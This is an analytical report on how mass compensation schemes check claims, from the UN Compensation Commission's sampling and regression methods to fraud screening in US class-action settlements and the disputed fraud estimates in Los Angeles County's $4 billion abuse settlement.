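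The panel wanted a margin of error of plus or minus five percentage points at 95% confidence. The standard formula for the sample size is *n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/0.05², where *p* is the share of claims with the feature being measured. The panel did not yet know what share of claims were valid, so it looked at the share of claimants who had listed each type of evidence on their forms. It set *p* to the share closest to 50%, because that requires the largest sample. In its example, 90% of one country's claimants cited passport or visa stamps, 40% cited a statement and 26% cited used tickets. Setting *p* at 40% gives a sample of 369 claims, whereas 90% would have given 139.

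A random sample gives a good estimate of the total owed but little information about any one claim. Suppose an administrator examines 400 randomly chosen claims and finds 40 invalid. It can estimate that 10% of all the claims are invalid, with a 95% margin of 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/400), or about 3 percentage points. If there are 100,000 claims for $2,500 each, then between about 7,000 and 13,000 are probably invalid, and paying them all would waste roughly $25 million. The administrator can reduce the total by that amount. But it has identified only 40 of the invalid claims, and the other 9,960 or so are among the 99,600 it has not examined.

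The commission could pay every unexamined claim in full and accept the loss. It could instead cut each $2,500 payment by 10%. If one claim in ten is invalid, nine honest claimants would then lose $250 each to cover the $2,250 still paid on the invalid one. Examining more claims would identify more of the invalid ones but bring back the expense that sampling was meant to avoid.

The category C panel paid in full. It sampled claims for mental pain and anguish from two groups of people with similar experiences. One consisted of Kuwaitis who had gone into hiding. The other consisted of citizens of OECD countries, mostly wealthy states, whom Iraq had targeted for hostage-taking. The samples produced these results:

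| Group and claim | Share of the sample that met the criteria |
|---|---|
| Kuwaitis forced into hiding | 99.5% |
| OECD citizens forced into hiding | 100% |
| OECD citizens held for more than three days | About 94% |

The panel then recommended payment for everyone in these groups, based on the number of days each claimant stated. If the sample was representative, about 6% of the detention claims received money without meeting the criteria. Some of those claimants may have been real hostages who had no proof.

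The category A panel justified extrapolation by citing courts that had used it. In *Cimino v. Raymark*, a Texas judge sorted 2,298 asbestos cases into five groups by disease. Juries set damages for a random sample from each group, and the judge gave every other claimant in the group the average award. In 1998 a federal appeals court overturned the extrapolated awards because the defendants were entitled to an individual decision on causation and damages. The Commission was not a court and did not need a jury, but the objection applies to any extrapolated award because nobody has examined the recipient's own case.

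### Estimating a reasonable loss

The Commission had to set an individual amount for each category C claim, but the forms and attachments for about 165,000 of the claims ran to some 7 million pages, far too many to read. Each claim covered an estimated three types of loss on average. For personal property and the costs of leaving, the Commission used regression, a statistical method that predicts one quantity from several others.

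The secretariat first removed extreme amounts and claims with obvious errors. It then fitted equations to 56,092 property claims to predict the logarithm of the amount claimed, because most claims were small and a few were very large. The predictors included the government that had submitted the claim, the claimant's age, sex, marital status, income and length of employment in Iraq or Kuwait, and the value of any car or bank account on the form. The secretariat fitted a similar model for transport, food and lodging costs to 7,343 claims. The panel awarded each claimant the lower of the predicted amount and the amount claimed.

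The property model accounted for 77% of the variation in the total amounts claimed, and the model for departure costs accounted for 49%. The secretariat tested the models on claims it had not used to build them and got similar results.

These percentages measure how well the models predicted the amounts people claimed, not what they actually lost. If everyone had inflated their losses by 30%, every prediction would have been 30% too high and the models would have fitted just as well. The secretariat decided against valuing a sample of claims by hand and fitting the models to those values, because the claims varied so much and the documents were of little use for setting a value. It did compare the property results with outside data on wealth in Iraq and Kuwait, and reported that the data generally supported them. That comparison is better evidence than the 77%, because claimants had no influence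 over the outside data.

Paying the lower of the claimed and predicted amounts can overpay a dishonest claimant and underpay an honest one. If the model predicts $6,000 for two people, one who lost $2,000 but claims $5,000 receives the full $5,000, while one who lost $12,000 and claims exactly that receives $6,000. The rule reduces claims above the predicted amount whether or not they are exaggerated, and it does nothing about exaggerated claims below that amount.

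For lost wages, the panel used a simpler formula: seven times the claimant's monthly pay before the invasion. In a set of 60,374 wage claims, the formula alone reduced the total by about 47%. People who had earned more than $750 a month received the formula amount or the amount they had claimed, whichever was lower. Lower earners received the formula amount even if they had asked for less, because many of them had struggled to express their losses on the form. Claimants reported their own monthly pay, although more than 92% had sent some evidence for their wage claims.

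Cars were easier to value because they had market prices. The panel paid the lowest of the amount claimed, the original cost and the price in a table of Kuwaiti market values by make, model and year. Claimants could not influence the table, so it limited exaggeration much more effectively than a model built from their own claims. Proof of ownership was weaker. Non-Kuwaiti claimants needed to give only the make or model, a registration or identification number and the car's original cost or value.

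These methods were fast. The panel recommended payment on all but 216 of the 62,337 claims in the second batch of category C, with an average award of about $6,800. The secretariat had limited the batch to common types of loss that posed no special problems, so the result does not mean that 99.7% of category C claims were genuine.

### Duplicates and corrections after the awards

To find duplicates within category A, the secretariat used a basic form of record linkage that compared claimants' names, passport numbers, nationalities and years of birth. It held back each "possible duplicate" for further analysis and returned the claim to the queue if it was not a duplicate. Many of the real duplicates were clerical errors. Several governments had sent the same claims more than once, and the secretariat had loaded some claims into its own system twice.

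UNCC's *Report and Recommendations Made by the Panel of Commissioners* (1995) identifies 20 duplicates in a batch of 1,904 category B claims. It also describes a harder problem, where several relatives filed separately for the same death. Each could have a valid claim, but the family shared a limit of $10,000. The forms often arrived in different government submissions, and the secretariat failed to connect some of them before awards were made. The panel later deducted $20,000 from one Kuwaiti submission and added smaller amounts to one from Jordan and one from Thailand.

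The Commission also had to enforce a rule that anyone who chose the higher category A sum could not claim in another category. In 1994 the Governing Council decided that people who had broken the rule would receive the lower sum and keep their other claims. This was lenient towards those who had misunderstood the form, but the category A panel objected that it disadvantaged claimants who had obeyed the rule and given up the chance of a larger award.

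When the secretariat checked the first category A claims in 1994, it could compare them with only some of the claims in other categories, because it had not yet loaded the rest into its database. It later ran an improved matching program over awards that the Council had already approved, according to its correction reports (UNCC, 2023). Article 41 of the Commission's rules allowed it to correct computational, clerical and other errors in those awards.

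In one set of corrections, UNCC (2023) recommended cutting 3,000 category A awards by a total of $11,967,000, an average of $3,989 each, and raising two others by $9,000. Moving a claimant from the higher sum to the lower one would have cut the award by only $1,500 for an individual or $3,000 for a family, so at least some of these awards must have been wrong for another reason.

Some of the errors had cost honest people money. UNCC (2023) confirmed that 1,874 claimants had chosen the higher sum on their paper forms, while the electronic versions showed the lower one. The Commission had finished with category A in 1996, but the Governing Council did not request this confirmation until December 2001. A fraud check would not have found the mistake, because the electronic claims were too low. Finding it required comparing them with the original forms.

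Late corrections also create the problem of recovering money already paid. By May 2004 the Commission had paid about $13 million more in category A than the total awarded then on its books, possibly because it had reduced some awards after paying them.

### The auditors' findings and Iraq's objections

The UN Board of Auditors examined the Commission's work in 2002 and 2003, when most of the claims were for large individual or corporate losses. It concluded that the Commission had generally followed its own rules and accepted practice for mass claims. But the Commission seemed to have reviewed most claims without "material evidence", and the Board found it difficult to conclude that the awards matched the real damage.

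Several cases show what the auditors meant. A luxury-goods shop received full compensation for stolen cash and stock on the word of one employee. In a claim for about $609,000, the Commission's experts wanted proof that the buyer had never received the goods. The claimant did not reply to the Commission's requests, but the Governing Council still awarded the full amount. The Commission answered that a missing reply did not by itself justify refusing payment, and that the panels judged such claims on the existing file and what they knew about similar claimants. That is reasonable for a $2,500 departure claim, where matching had already shown that most documents would add little, but much harder to defend for a commercial claim of that size, where one more inquiry would have cost little compared with the award.

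The auditors were also concerned that some claimants might be paid twice. Some files mentioned a "potential duplication of claims" with no sign that anyone had followed it up. The Commission replied that it was extremely vigilant but did not always record its cross-checks in the individual file. Its consultants generally accepted a claimant's statement that he had received no other compensation. In one case they did not look into insurance even though the claimant had enclosed his policies. The Commission said that fuller checks would have been costly and could not have been done within its deadlines.

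The UN's internal auditors reviewed a sample of planned awards worth $2.2 billion. The Commission cancelled $3.35 million in response. The auditors wanted it to reconsider another $657 million, but it refused, saying the recommendation went beyond the scope of an audit. Nobody showed that the $657 million was wrongly awarded. The disagreement was partly about who had the authority to question a panel's judgement.

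Even a correct award could fail to reach the claimant, because the Commission sent the money to governments to distribute. Internal auditors recommended in 1998 that it require audit certificates for these payments. The Governing Council agreed in 2003, after the Commission had paid out $18 billion. Staff made a few visits to review national payment systems but did not ask even a sample of claimants whether the money had arrived.

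Iraq could provide useful evidence on large claims, but it could hardly do so for the hundreds of thousands of departure claims in category A. The Commission sent Iraq regular reports on the claims and invited its comments, but the category A reports were mostly statistical. In one larger case, Iraq objected that a purchase was to take effect only after the buyer obtained a letter of credit, which had never happened. The Commission's own consultant noticed the same problem, but the Commission still accepted the purchase as a loss. The Commission also said that, to avoid double payment, it had asked Iraq for details of compensation awarded elsewhere and had deducted those sums where appropriate.

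### The Register of Damage for Ukraine

The Council of Europe set up the Register of Damage for Ukraine in 2023 to record losses from Russia's invasion. Individuals file through Diia, the Ukrainian government's online service, which confirms their identity before they submit a claim. This should make repeat claims much easier to detect than they were for the UN Commission, which had to infer from typed names and passport numbers whether two forms came from the same person.

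By December 2025 the Register had received more than 80,000 claims, far fewer than the Commission's 2.69 million. The Register decides which claims are eligible for recording but does not set amounts or pay compensation. Governments signed a treaty that month to create a separate claims commission for that work. The new commission will need evidence that the damage occurred, that Russia's invasion caused it and that the amount is right.

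## How do online settlements screen out automated and invented claimants?

Ukraine's Register of Damage can confirm a claimant's identity through a government service, but American consumer settlements rarely have an equivalent. Most of their claims arrive through web forms that anyone can open, and finding duplicates solves only a small part of the problem. Digital Disbursements' *Digital Payments in Class Actions and Mass Torts* (2025) includes a breakdown by ClaimScore, a company that scores settlement claims for fraud. Of the fraud it identified in 2024, ClaimScore attributed 67% to wholly fictitious people, 26% to identities that mixed real and invented details, and only 7% to people who filed repeatedly under variations of their own details. These are ClaimScore's own classifications, not proven cases.

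### Why mass filing pays

The Evenflo booster-seat case followed the usual sequence for a claims-made settlement. Parents alleged that the company had advertised its "Big Kid" seat as safer than it was, and Evenflo, which denied wrongdoing, agreed to pay $3.5 million. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Support of Motion for Final Approval* (2026) describes the next steps. The administrator, Epiq, sent 957,858 notices by email and postcard to buyers whose contact details it had, then advertised online to reach the others. Each buyer could file one claim, for up to two seats. Buyers with valid claims share the cash left after fees and costs, and each also receives at least one $25 credit for Evenflo products. The settlement doesn't limit the total number of credits.

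For years, the main complaint about class action settlements was that too few people filed claims. Class Defense Blog, which sides with companies facing class actions, cites a Federal Trade Commission study in which the median settlement drew claims from 9% of the people notified. Courts pushed to make claiming easier. Online forms spread, judges grew reluctant to require receipts, and fewer forms required a signature under penalty of perjury. Chiodo (2024) explains in *Attack of the Bots* that this once seemed safe because hardly anyone would commit fraud for $5 before software could file the same claim tens of thousands of times.

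Digital payment removed another obstacle to fraud. An executive at a Canadian administrator told Chiodo that it had worked "like gasoline on a bonfire". A fraudster who asks for paper cheques needs addresses where he can collect them and a bank that will accept cheques made out to strangers. A transfer to a digital wallet avoids both problems.

A prosecution announced in July 2026 suggests how profitable false claims can be. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of New York, in *Greece man arrested, charged with stealing hundreds of thousands of dollars* (2026), alleges that a man from Greece, New York, received about 27,052 payments from roughly 107 settlements between January 2022 and December 2025. It puts the total at about $1.3 million, or $48 per payment. Insurance Journal's *After Losing Job and Crypto, Man Falsely Claimed $1.3M* (2026) reports that, according to an FBI agent's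 affidavit, the man said he had used a fake-name generator and paid a helper abroad $600 a month to file the claims. Four years at that rate would cost $28,800, about 2% of the alleged takings. The charges have not been proved.

### Claim codes for known buyers

An administrator that has a list of buyers can send each of them a unique code. Anyone who files with that code has received the notice or has access to the buyer's email or post. The method worked well in *Opperman v. Kong Technologies*, a case about phone apps that had allegedly copied their users' contact lists. According to the users' lawyers in *Unopposed Administrative Motion for Direction Regarding Potentially Fraudulent Claims* (2017), the administrator, KCC, suspected fraud in 5,924 claims, all of them among the 46,682 filed without an emailed code.

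A code is weak evidence that a claim is accurate, since a genuine app user could still overstate how many apps he had used. Someone could also steal or buy a code. The main weakness, though, is that an administrator can send codes only to people it knows about. KCC did not suspect the other 40,758 claims without codes, so rejecting every claim that lacked one would have turned away about seven unsuspected claims for each suspected one.

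Coded claims also give a rough idea of how many genuine buyers file claims. In the Evenflo case, 31,823 claims used an ID from a notice, which is 3.3% of the notices sent. Another 697,945 online claims came from people to whom Epiq had sent no notice. If all of those were genuine, a 3.3% response rate would imply about 21 million more buyers, while the parents' complaint referred only to "millions" of seats. Most of those claims therefore can't have been genuine, unless people who got no notice were far more likely to claim than people who did. The estimate is too rough to show whether Epiq rejected the right claims, because the number of genuine buyers could plausibly be the 40,432 it approved or twice that.

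### Internet addresses, devices and homes

Computers that share a connection usually show websites the same internet address, so many claims from one internet address suggest a single filer. KCC traced 5,419 of the suspect Opperman claims to one internet address. Those claims listed only six street addresses, with small variations such as different apartment numbers. One single-family house in Toledo, Ohio, appeared in 976 claims, with apartment numbers as high as 988. A check for identical street addresses would have missed most of these.

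The other 505 suspect claims came from eleven internet addresses, with 16 to 143 claims from each. Sixteen claims could come from a student house, so KCC looked for other signs of fraud. Claims from seven of the addresses averaged more than 7.4 apps, compared with 3.7 for claims generally. One batch had first names such as "NTXMK" and "VPVFF", and another repeated one man's name with stray punctuation. KCC also recognised some of the addresses from earlier frauds.

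ABA Journal's *Federal judge wants nearly 6,000 potentially fraudulent claims in app settlement* reports that the lawyers estimated the suspect claims could have drawn $400,000 from the $5.3 million settlement. In Tigar (2018), *Order of Referral to United States Attorney*, the judge referred the claims to federal prosecutors but took no position on whether they should bring charges. Lawyers often cite Opperman as an example of settlement fraud. The court filings show that KCC had unusually good reasons to flag the claims, but not that a court found them false.

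A fraudster can avoid this check by sending each claim through a different proxy, an intermediate computer that hides the sender's address. The helper in the New York case allegedly filed through a proxy. Some administrators also use device fingerprinting, which recognises a computer by its browser and settings even when its internet address changes. That should help against one machine using many proxies, but not against a group of people who each use their own phone. Administrators told Claims Journal that such groups, using stolen identities, increasingly file the false claims that bots used to file.

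Clustering also flags honest people, including families, students in a hall of residence and customers of mobile networks that put many phones behind one IP address. The largest group may be clients of intermediaries, which are businesses or professionals that submit claims for others. Lewis (2026) writes for Kroll, an administrator that sells screening services. *Addressing the Challenges Created by Bulk Filers in Modern Class Action Administration* describes apps that search customers' email or financial accounts for signs that they qualify for a settlement, then charge a fee to file their claims. The administrator receives many standard forms from a few devices, although many of the claims are valid.

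Lewis also warns that these apps often accept a customer's word that they made a purchase, and that fraudsters sometimes hide among the apps' clients. He recommends judging who files the claims as well as how many they file. An administrator could ask the app for the email receipt or bank record that led it to file, which would be better evidence than any internet address.

### Email addresses and timing

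Many administrators check the age of a claimant's email domain, the part after the @ sign, because a fraudster can register a new domain and create thousands of addresses on it. Digital Disbursements, which pays settlement claimants on behalf of administrators, counted 30.5 million claims in 2023 from domains less than three years old. It also treats a foreign domain as suspicious when only people in the United States can claim.

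Once administrators started checking the age and country of claimants' email domains, many fraudsters apparently moved to Hotmail and Outlook. Both domains are American and more than ten years old, and it is easy to create addresses there in bulk. Digital Disbursements counted 63,243 claims from them in 2021 and 52.7 million in 2023. It advises against rejecting all these claims because honest people use the same services. The age and country checks can also flag honest claimants, such as an employee of a new company or an immigrant who has kept an email address from home.

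Timing is weaker evidence about any single claim. A sudden burst of claims can come from software, and Chiodo reports that more than 10 million users tried to open one Canadian administrator's website in a day. A burst can also follow a popular video, and Foley & Lardner note that several settlements have gone viral on TikTok and Twitter. Lewis says that the first batch of claims may come entirely from filing apps, before class members have received their notices. Administrators can limit how quickly a device submits forms, but a fraudster can stay below the limit by submitting them slowly. A burst is therefore a better reason to examine claims more closely than to reject them.

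### Shared payment accounts

Administrators look for multiple claims that name the same bank account, postal address or digital wallet, because a fraudster needs somewhere to receive the money. Digital Disbursements calls this a strong sign of fraud, although it notes that some settlements allow more than one claim per household. The check will also flag couples who use a joint account.

The alleged New York scheme used more than 480 accounts at eight financial institutions, as well as PayPal, to collect about 27,052 payments from 107 settlements. At an average of 253 payments per settlement, each payment in a case could have gone to a different account, and an administrator checking only its own case would have found no repetition. Spread evenly across 480 accounts, however, the payments from all the settlements would come to about 56 per account. The real payments were probably less evenly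 spread, but a bank or payment company that serves many administrators could still see a pattern that no single administrator could.

Banks noticed suspicious payments from one Canadian settlement. The grocery company Loblaw and its parent had agreed to a $500 million settlement over an alleged scheme to fix the price of bread. Global News' *Payouts are hitting Canadian bank accounts in bread price-fixing settlement* reports that claimants needed no proof of purchase and received $49.11, or $24.11 if they had already had a Loblaw gift card. The payments went out in May 2026. According to HeadTopics' *Loblaw Bread Settlement Fraud*, which cites court records, three small banks then told the administrator, Verita Global, that many of the transfers were going into the same accounts. One customer had deposited about 1,000 of them.

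Interac, which runs Canada's e-transfer network, first estimated that $3.7 million of the payments were suspicious and possibly fraudulent. Within a month the estimate rose to $8.5 million. That is about 173,000 payments of $49.11 each, or about 2% of the $404 million that the companies agreed to pay in addition to the earlier gift cards.

The payment method seems to have hidden the pattern until then. Claimants received links by email that let them deposit the money in a Canadian bank account. Fraudsters without such an account registered claims under many email addresses, then offered the links on the social-media app RedNote to people who had one, in return for a share of the money. When the claims were filed, the administrator could see only different email addresses. If it had asked each claimant for a bank account number at the start, it might have found the repeated accounts before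 paying anyone.

### Requests for documents

The Opperman lawyers told the judge that KCC could either reject all the suspect claims or ask for documents first. Under the second option, each claimant would have had one week to email a copy of a government ID, with a utility bill if the ID didn't show the current address. KCC would have denied the claim of anyone who didn't reply. This is a good test against software that invents names, because every reply takes effort. But while an ID shows that a person exists and perhaps where he lives, it doesn't show that he bought the product or used the app.

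Larger payments make forgery more tempting. A settlement over diesel emissions from Ram and Jeep vehicles paid between $990 and $3,075 per claim. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of New York alleges that a man it charged received nine of those payments, totalling $27,060, and had submitted at least five forged driver's licences. Investigators say they also found altered documents with fake names and a computer folder labelled "ready for claims". Proof of purchase is no more reliable, since Class Defense Blog reports that fraudsters now use software to fake it too.

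Honest claimants fail document checks when they miss the email, have moved house or threw away the receipt years ago. Others may reasonably decide not to send a stranger a copy of their passport for $30. Requiring only details on a form is much easier on honest claimants, but it stops few false claims. According to ClaimDepot's *Evenflo Big Kid Booster Seat $3.5M Class Action Settlement*, buyers without an ID from a notice had to provide purchase details or documents, and Epiq still received nearly 700,000 online claims from people it had not notified.

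### Combining the signals

Each sign of fraud can have an innocent explanation, so administrators usually count how many a claim has. In the Evenflo case, many claims had between 2 and 15 signs, and Epiq accepted those with fewer than three. On 2 February 2026, the parents' lawyers told the court that about 239,606 claims had been "submitted and verified", although Epiq was still analysing a large number for fraud. By 24 February only 75,785 remained valid, according to Levine. The judge approved the settlement on 25 February (Hagens Berman, *$3.5M Settlement Granted Final Approval and Settlement Class Certified*, 2026).

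The number of accepted claims had fallen by 68% in about three weeks. If $2.5 million were left after costs, the lower of Levine's two assumptions, the average claim would pay about $10 on the first count and $33 on the second, so the final screening would have roughly tripled the average payment. It also removed about 164,000 claims that lawyers had told a court were verified, and the totals don't show how many of those were false.

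Reported totals also vary for other settlements. In the eyelash serum case, Claims Journal reports just over 110,000 valid claims, while Foley & Lardner reports just under 200,000.

Counting signals also assumes that each one adds separate evidence. A married couple who both file from home may share an internet address, a street address and a bank account, three signals with one innocent cause. If Epiq counted each one separately, it would have rejected the couple. A careful fraudster who gives every claim its own proxy, Outlook address and bank account would show none of the three. As with record linkage, a better score would give less weight to signals that tend to occur together.

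### The figure of 80 million suspect claims

Many articles about settlement fraud repeat the statistic that administrators received more than 80 million suspect claims in 2023, an increase of 19,000% in two years, but they describe its source differently. The opening summary of Jones Day's *Rising Fraudulent Claims Submitted To Class Action Settlement Funds Heighten Settlement Risk* (2024) attributes the figure to "one claims administrator" and calls the claims fraudulent, although the body of the paper names Digital Disbursements and quotes its more cautious wording. Chiodo attributes the figure to a provider of banking services, and Claims Journal attributes it to a payment processor.

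The figure comes from Digital Disbursements, a payment company owned by Western Alliance Bank. Administrators hire it to pay claimants, but it doesn't decide who qualifies. Western Alliance Bank's *Class Action and Mass Tort Settlements See 19,000% Explosion* (2024) refers to claims with "significant indicia of fraud", which means that the company flagged them, not that administrators rejected all 80 million or that anyone proved them false.

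Digital Disbursements sells fraud screening, and the announcement promotes it. The bank also placed the same text in ABA Journal, under the title *Second Annual Report Highlights Magnitude of Growing Fraud Problem*, with a label that identified it as advertising. Others who discuss the problem have interests too. Jones Day advises companies on how to limit their risk from these claims, and the head of one administrator told Claims Journal that firms like his charge more when they have more claims to review. None of this makes the number wrong, but it is a good reason to check it against the company's other figures:

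| Year | Settlements the company was hired for | Flagged claims | Claims that shared a payment destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 80 | 421,584 | 1,135,180 |
| 2022 | 175 | 1,970,381 | 8,890,269 |
| 2023 | 323 | 80,879,604 | 42,035,674 |
| 2024 | 558 | 48,348,541 | 19,601,545 |

Jones Day says the company uses dozens of signals, but the company's 2025 report doesn't specify how many it takes to flag a claim. The company calls a shared payment destination a strong sign of fraud, yet in 2021 and 2022 far more claims shared one than the company flagged in total. In 2023, it flagged more claims than shared a payment destination. Either fraudsters abruptly changed their methods or the company changed its rule, and a rule change would account for some of the 19,000% increase.

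The company's own growth also explains part of the increase. It took on four times as many settlements in 2023 as in 2021, so flagged claims rose 192-fold in total but about 48-fold per settlement. Claims with a shared payment destination, which are more clearly defined, still rose about ninefold per settlement.

The share of claims a company flags also depends heavily on its definitions and its clients. Jones Day infers from the company's data that the company handled about 135 million claims in 2023, which would mean it flagged 60% of them. Tremendous, another payment company, rated 22.8% of claims in 2024 and 2025 as high or medium risk.

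Digital Disbursements calls the 2024 drop in fraudulent claims the first on record and credits screening technology, including its own. But it reports that its software blocked 723 million attempted claims that year before submission, up from 26 million in 2023. The 2024 figure is about twice the population of the United States, so most of the attempts probably came from automated programs that tried repeatedly. Blocked and flagged claims together rose about sevenfold. Blocking also makes errors harder to find, because an honest buyer who can't submit the form never appears among the claims.

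Better evidence comes from settlements with more claims than possible claimants. Foley & Lardner describe a Wisconsin case in which a settlement covering at most about 18,000 people drew more than 780,000 claims. Even if every eligible person had filed, about 98% of the claims would have been false or duplicated. Artsana, another maker of booster seats, had sold roughly 875,000 seats and received more than 3.3 million claims, so at least 73% could not have been genuine first claims. The company then asked the court not to approve the settlement it had negotiated. These percentages don't depend on any fraud signal, but they don't show which claims were false.

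## What can be checked when the main evidence is the claimant's own account?

Sexual abuse in Los Angeles County's juvenile halls, foster homes and children's shelter happened in private, often to children who were too frightened to report it. An administrator therefore can't compare the claims with a known total, the way claims for booster seats can be compared with the number of seats sold.

In April 2025 Los Angeles County agreed to pay $4 billion to settle claims of child sexual abuse, the largest settlement of its kind in US history. Insurance Journal's *LA County Told to Pause $4B in Abuse Payouts* (2026) reports that a 2019 California law, AB 218, had lifted the time limit on these lawsuits against government agencies. CBS News' *Most claims in nearly $5 billion LA County child sex abuse settlements* reports that some claims go back to 1959 and most concern the 1980s, 1990s and 2000s.

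Los Angeles County announced the $4 billion deal with a reported 6,800 claimants. The number of claimants later passed 11,000 but the total stayed the same, so the average payout before legal fees fell from about $590,000 to about $360,000.

### Settling before checking

The county checked very little before it agreed to pay. The Los Angeles Times' *In the biggest sex abuse settlement in U.S. history* (2025) reports that the county's lawyers took no depositions (interviews under oath before a trial) and did not know the names of thousands of plaintiffs. Most of the lawsuits used a pseudonym for the plaintiff, did not name the abuser, and described the abuse in a sentence or two.

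The county settled to avoid the financial risk of trials. In 2023 a jury had awarded $135 million over a teacher's abuse of two students in the Moreno Valley school district, and 30 verdicts of that size would have cost more than the whole settlement. The county's decision to settle is therefore weak evidence that any particular claim is true.

State law did require one check. Plaintiffs over 40 had to file a therapist's certificate stating that there was a "reasonable basis" to believe the abuse had occurred. Downtown LA Law Group (DTLA), which represents nearly a quarter of the plaintiffs, filed many lawsuits for clients over 40 without one. The county's lawyers did not object because they wanted those cases included in the settlement. DTLA says it has since filed nearly all the certificates.

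The main review was to come after the deal. Louis Meisinger, a retired judge, would read a fact sheet from each plaintiff and set an award between $100,000 and $3 million. If he believed a claim was fraudulent, the county could offer $50,000 to resolve it or remove it from the settlement, leaving the plaintiff to pursue it in court. Under the rules as of October 2025, a plaintiff could also skip the review and take $150,000.

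The $150,000 option spares survivors from describing the abuse again. But it is also the obvious choice for someone with an invented story, because the review could expose them, and they might get only $100,000 even if they passed. The UN Compensation Commission took a similar risk with its fixed sums, but those were far smaller.

The county tightened its checks after press reports of fraud. *Judge to vet L.A. County abuse settlement* (Ellis, 2025) reports that the county hired Daniel Buckley, a former presiding judge of its Superior Court, to vet DTLA's cases. *LA County DA calls for delay in sex abuse settlement payments* (ABC7, 2026) describes terms that required the county to vet every claim and each plaintiff to summarize the abuse in writing under penalty of perjury. The article does not make clear whether those terms covered the $4 billion deal or only a second settlement, for $828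 million with 414 other plaintiffs, which the county approved in October 2025.

Closer checking would have been affordable from the start. One percent of $4 billion is $40 million, or about $3,600 per claim, which would probably pay for a long interview and a search of school and court records.

### Cash for plaintiffs

Los Angeles Times reporters spent two weeks outside a county benefits office and found seven people who said recruiters there had paid them to sue. DTLA had filed all seven lawsuits. Most of the seven said they had suffered abuse in juvenile halls but had not planned to sue until someone offered them cash. Two said recruiters had told them to make up a story.

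One man said a recruiter gave him about $20 and a script. The recruiter told him not to worry about fact-checking, because the county had no records of who was in its facilities decades ago. He had lost the script by the time the law firm, DTLA, called, so he improvised. The call lasted less than ten minutes. DTLA then sued on his behalf over abuse in Central Juvenile Hall, where he says he was never held. Another man gave a relative's name and a false birth date, then repeated a story he had heard other people tell. He said he learned ten minutes after his call that the firm had accepted his case.

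The newspaper later raised its count to nine paid plaintiffs, four of whom said they had fabricated their claims. This proportion can't be used to estimate the fraud rate, because the reporters looked for people whom recruiters had paid, and all nine were clients of one firm. The other five also show why payment is a poor test of whether a claim is true, since a survivor who needs money may accept $50 to file a genuine one.

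DTLA denies paying clients to sue and says it never authorised anyone to do so. Another firm, Becker Law Group, told the court that four clients had recently said they were not abused. Slater Slater Schulman, which has about 3,700 clients in the settlement, said that one of its plaintiffs "should not have been included".

### The district attorney's 81%

Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles County district attorney, opened a criminal investigation in November 2025. On 10 June 2026 he asked the court to stop the payments until the end of the year. His office's *District Attorney Hochman Files Application to Intervene* (2026) quotes his belief that fraudulent claims "may account for as much as 81 percent of those seeking compensation", which would be about 8,900 claims.

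His court filing did not explain how he reached the figure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LA County DA claims four in five cases*. The Los Angeles Times' *$4-billion sex abuse case in limbo* reports that he gave a partial answer at a hearing on 15 June. He said databases available to his office suggested that the vast majority of plaintiffs had never lived in the facilities where they said they were abused. He would not name the databases in open court but offered to give the judge the details in private.

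Hochman called what he had found "fraud indicators", so the 81% is the share of claims that were flagged. No court had rejected those claims, and prosecutors had not proved them false.

Plaintiffs' lawyers replied that the district attorney's data were faulty. One client on his fraud list had lived at the children's shelter, according to school transcripts. A 63-year-old man said that prosecutors had flagged his claim because they could find no record of him. He says he was abused at the same shelter and in a juvenile hall.

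### What a missing custody record proves

A missing custody record is weaker evidence of fabrication when more true residents' records have been lost. Suppose that 10,000 people file claims and 20% of them never lived in the facility, so those 2,000 have no custody record. If the county has lost the records of 40% of the 8,000 true residents, another 3,200 honest claimants have no record either. The probability that a claim without a record is fabricated is then 2,000/5,200, or about 38%.

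If the county has lost only 5% of the records, just 400 honest claimants lack one, and the probability rises to 2,000/2,400, or about 83%. In general, if *b* is the fabricated share of claims and *l* is the share of true residents' records that are lost:

probability that a claim without a record is fabricated = *b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)*l*)

The calculation also works in reverse. Hochman has not said that the 81% are simply the claims with no matching record, but if they were, the share of claimants who had never lived in the facilities would be (0.81 − *l*)/(1 − *l*):

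| True residents' records lost | Claimants who never lived there |
|---|---|
| 0% | 81% |
| 40% | 68% |
| 60% | 53% |
| 80% | 5% |

For the true share to be 20%, about 76% of the records would have to be missing. That many could be missing, because state law requires California counties to destroy many juvenile records, and one plaintiffs' lawyer told the court that the information was "largely gone". But the Los Angeles Times' *Judge rejects L.A. County prosecutor's request to freeze $4-billion sex abuse payout* (2026) reports Hochman's claim that his office keeps older records of juvenile delinquency cases that nobody else vetting the claims can see. If those files are nearly complete, a missing record is strong evidence against someone who says he was in a juvenile hall. It would be much weaker evidence against someone who says he was in the children's shelter, because a child could be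 placed there without being accused of a crime.

Investigators could estimate the share of custody records that are missing by taking people whom school transcripts, medical files or old court papers place in a facility and looking them up in the district attorney's databases. If 150 of 200 such people appeared, about 25% of the records would be missing. The true share might be higher, since people whose school records have survived may be more likely to have surviving custody records. Investigators would also need a separate estimate for each facility and decade, because a database could be nearly complete for 2005 and almost empty for 1965. The one client whom school transcripts placed at the shelter shows only that some records are missing.

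A matching record shows only that someone with the claimant's name lived in the facility. A former resident can still invent the abuse, and a stranger can use a former resident's name. Records are therefore most useful for catching the crudest fabrications, such as those of people who were never in custody.

### The refusal of a freeze and the cost of waiting

Judge Lawrence Riff refused Hochman's request on 25 June 2026. He reasoned that the county's elected supervisors had chosen to pay despite the fraud allegations, and that a disagreement between them and an elected district attorney was political rather than legal. He did not decide whether the 81% figure was right.

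Hochman argued that the county would struggle to recover money from false claimants once it had paid them, and that early payments could hide financial trails. He also argued that genuine survivors would receive more if the administrator removed the false claims. MyNewsLA's *Judge Denies DA Hochman's Request to Stay Abuse Payouts* (2026) adds that he was willing to clear verified hardship cases first. The plaintiffs' lawyers answered that he was not a party to the binding agreements their clients had signed. One also pointed out that the county would pay in instalments over five years, so prosecutors would have time to investigate before it had paid most of the money.

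Many survivors have borrowed against their expected payouts at high interest. One man said at the court's June hearing that he expected loans of roughly $10,000 to grow to about $25,000. Raymond Boucher, a lead lawyer for the plaintiffs, estimated that a six-month delay could cost survivors up to $30 million and said some of his clients would die before they were paid.

The first round of payments was about $600 million, so by Boucher's estimate a freeze would have needed to keep at least 5% of that from false claimants to cover the borrowing costs. A fraud rate of 20% would put about $120 million at risk, if false claims received average amounts. But a freeze saves that money only if investigators can identify the false claims before it ends, and Hochman had not shown publicly that they could. Paying well-supported claims first and investigating the rest between instalments would probably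 have cost survivors less than stopping all payments.

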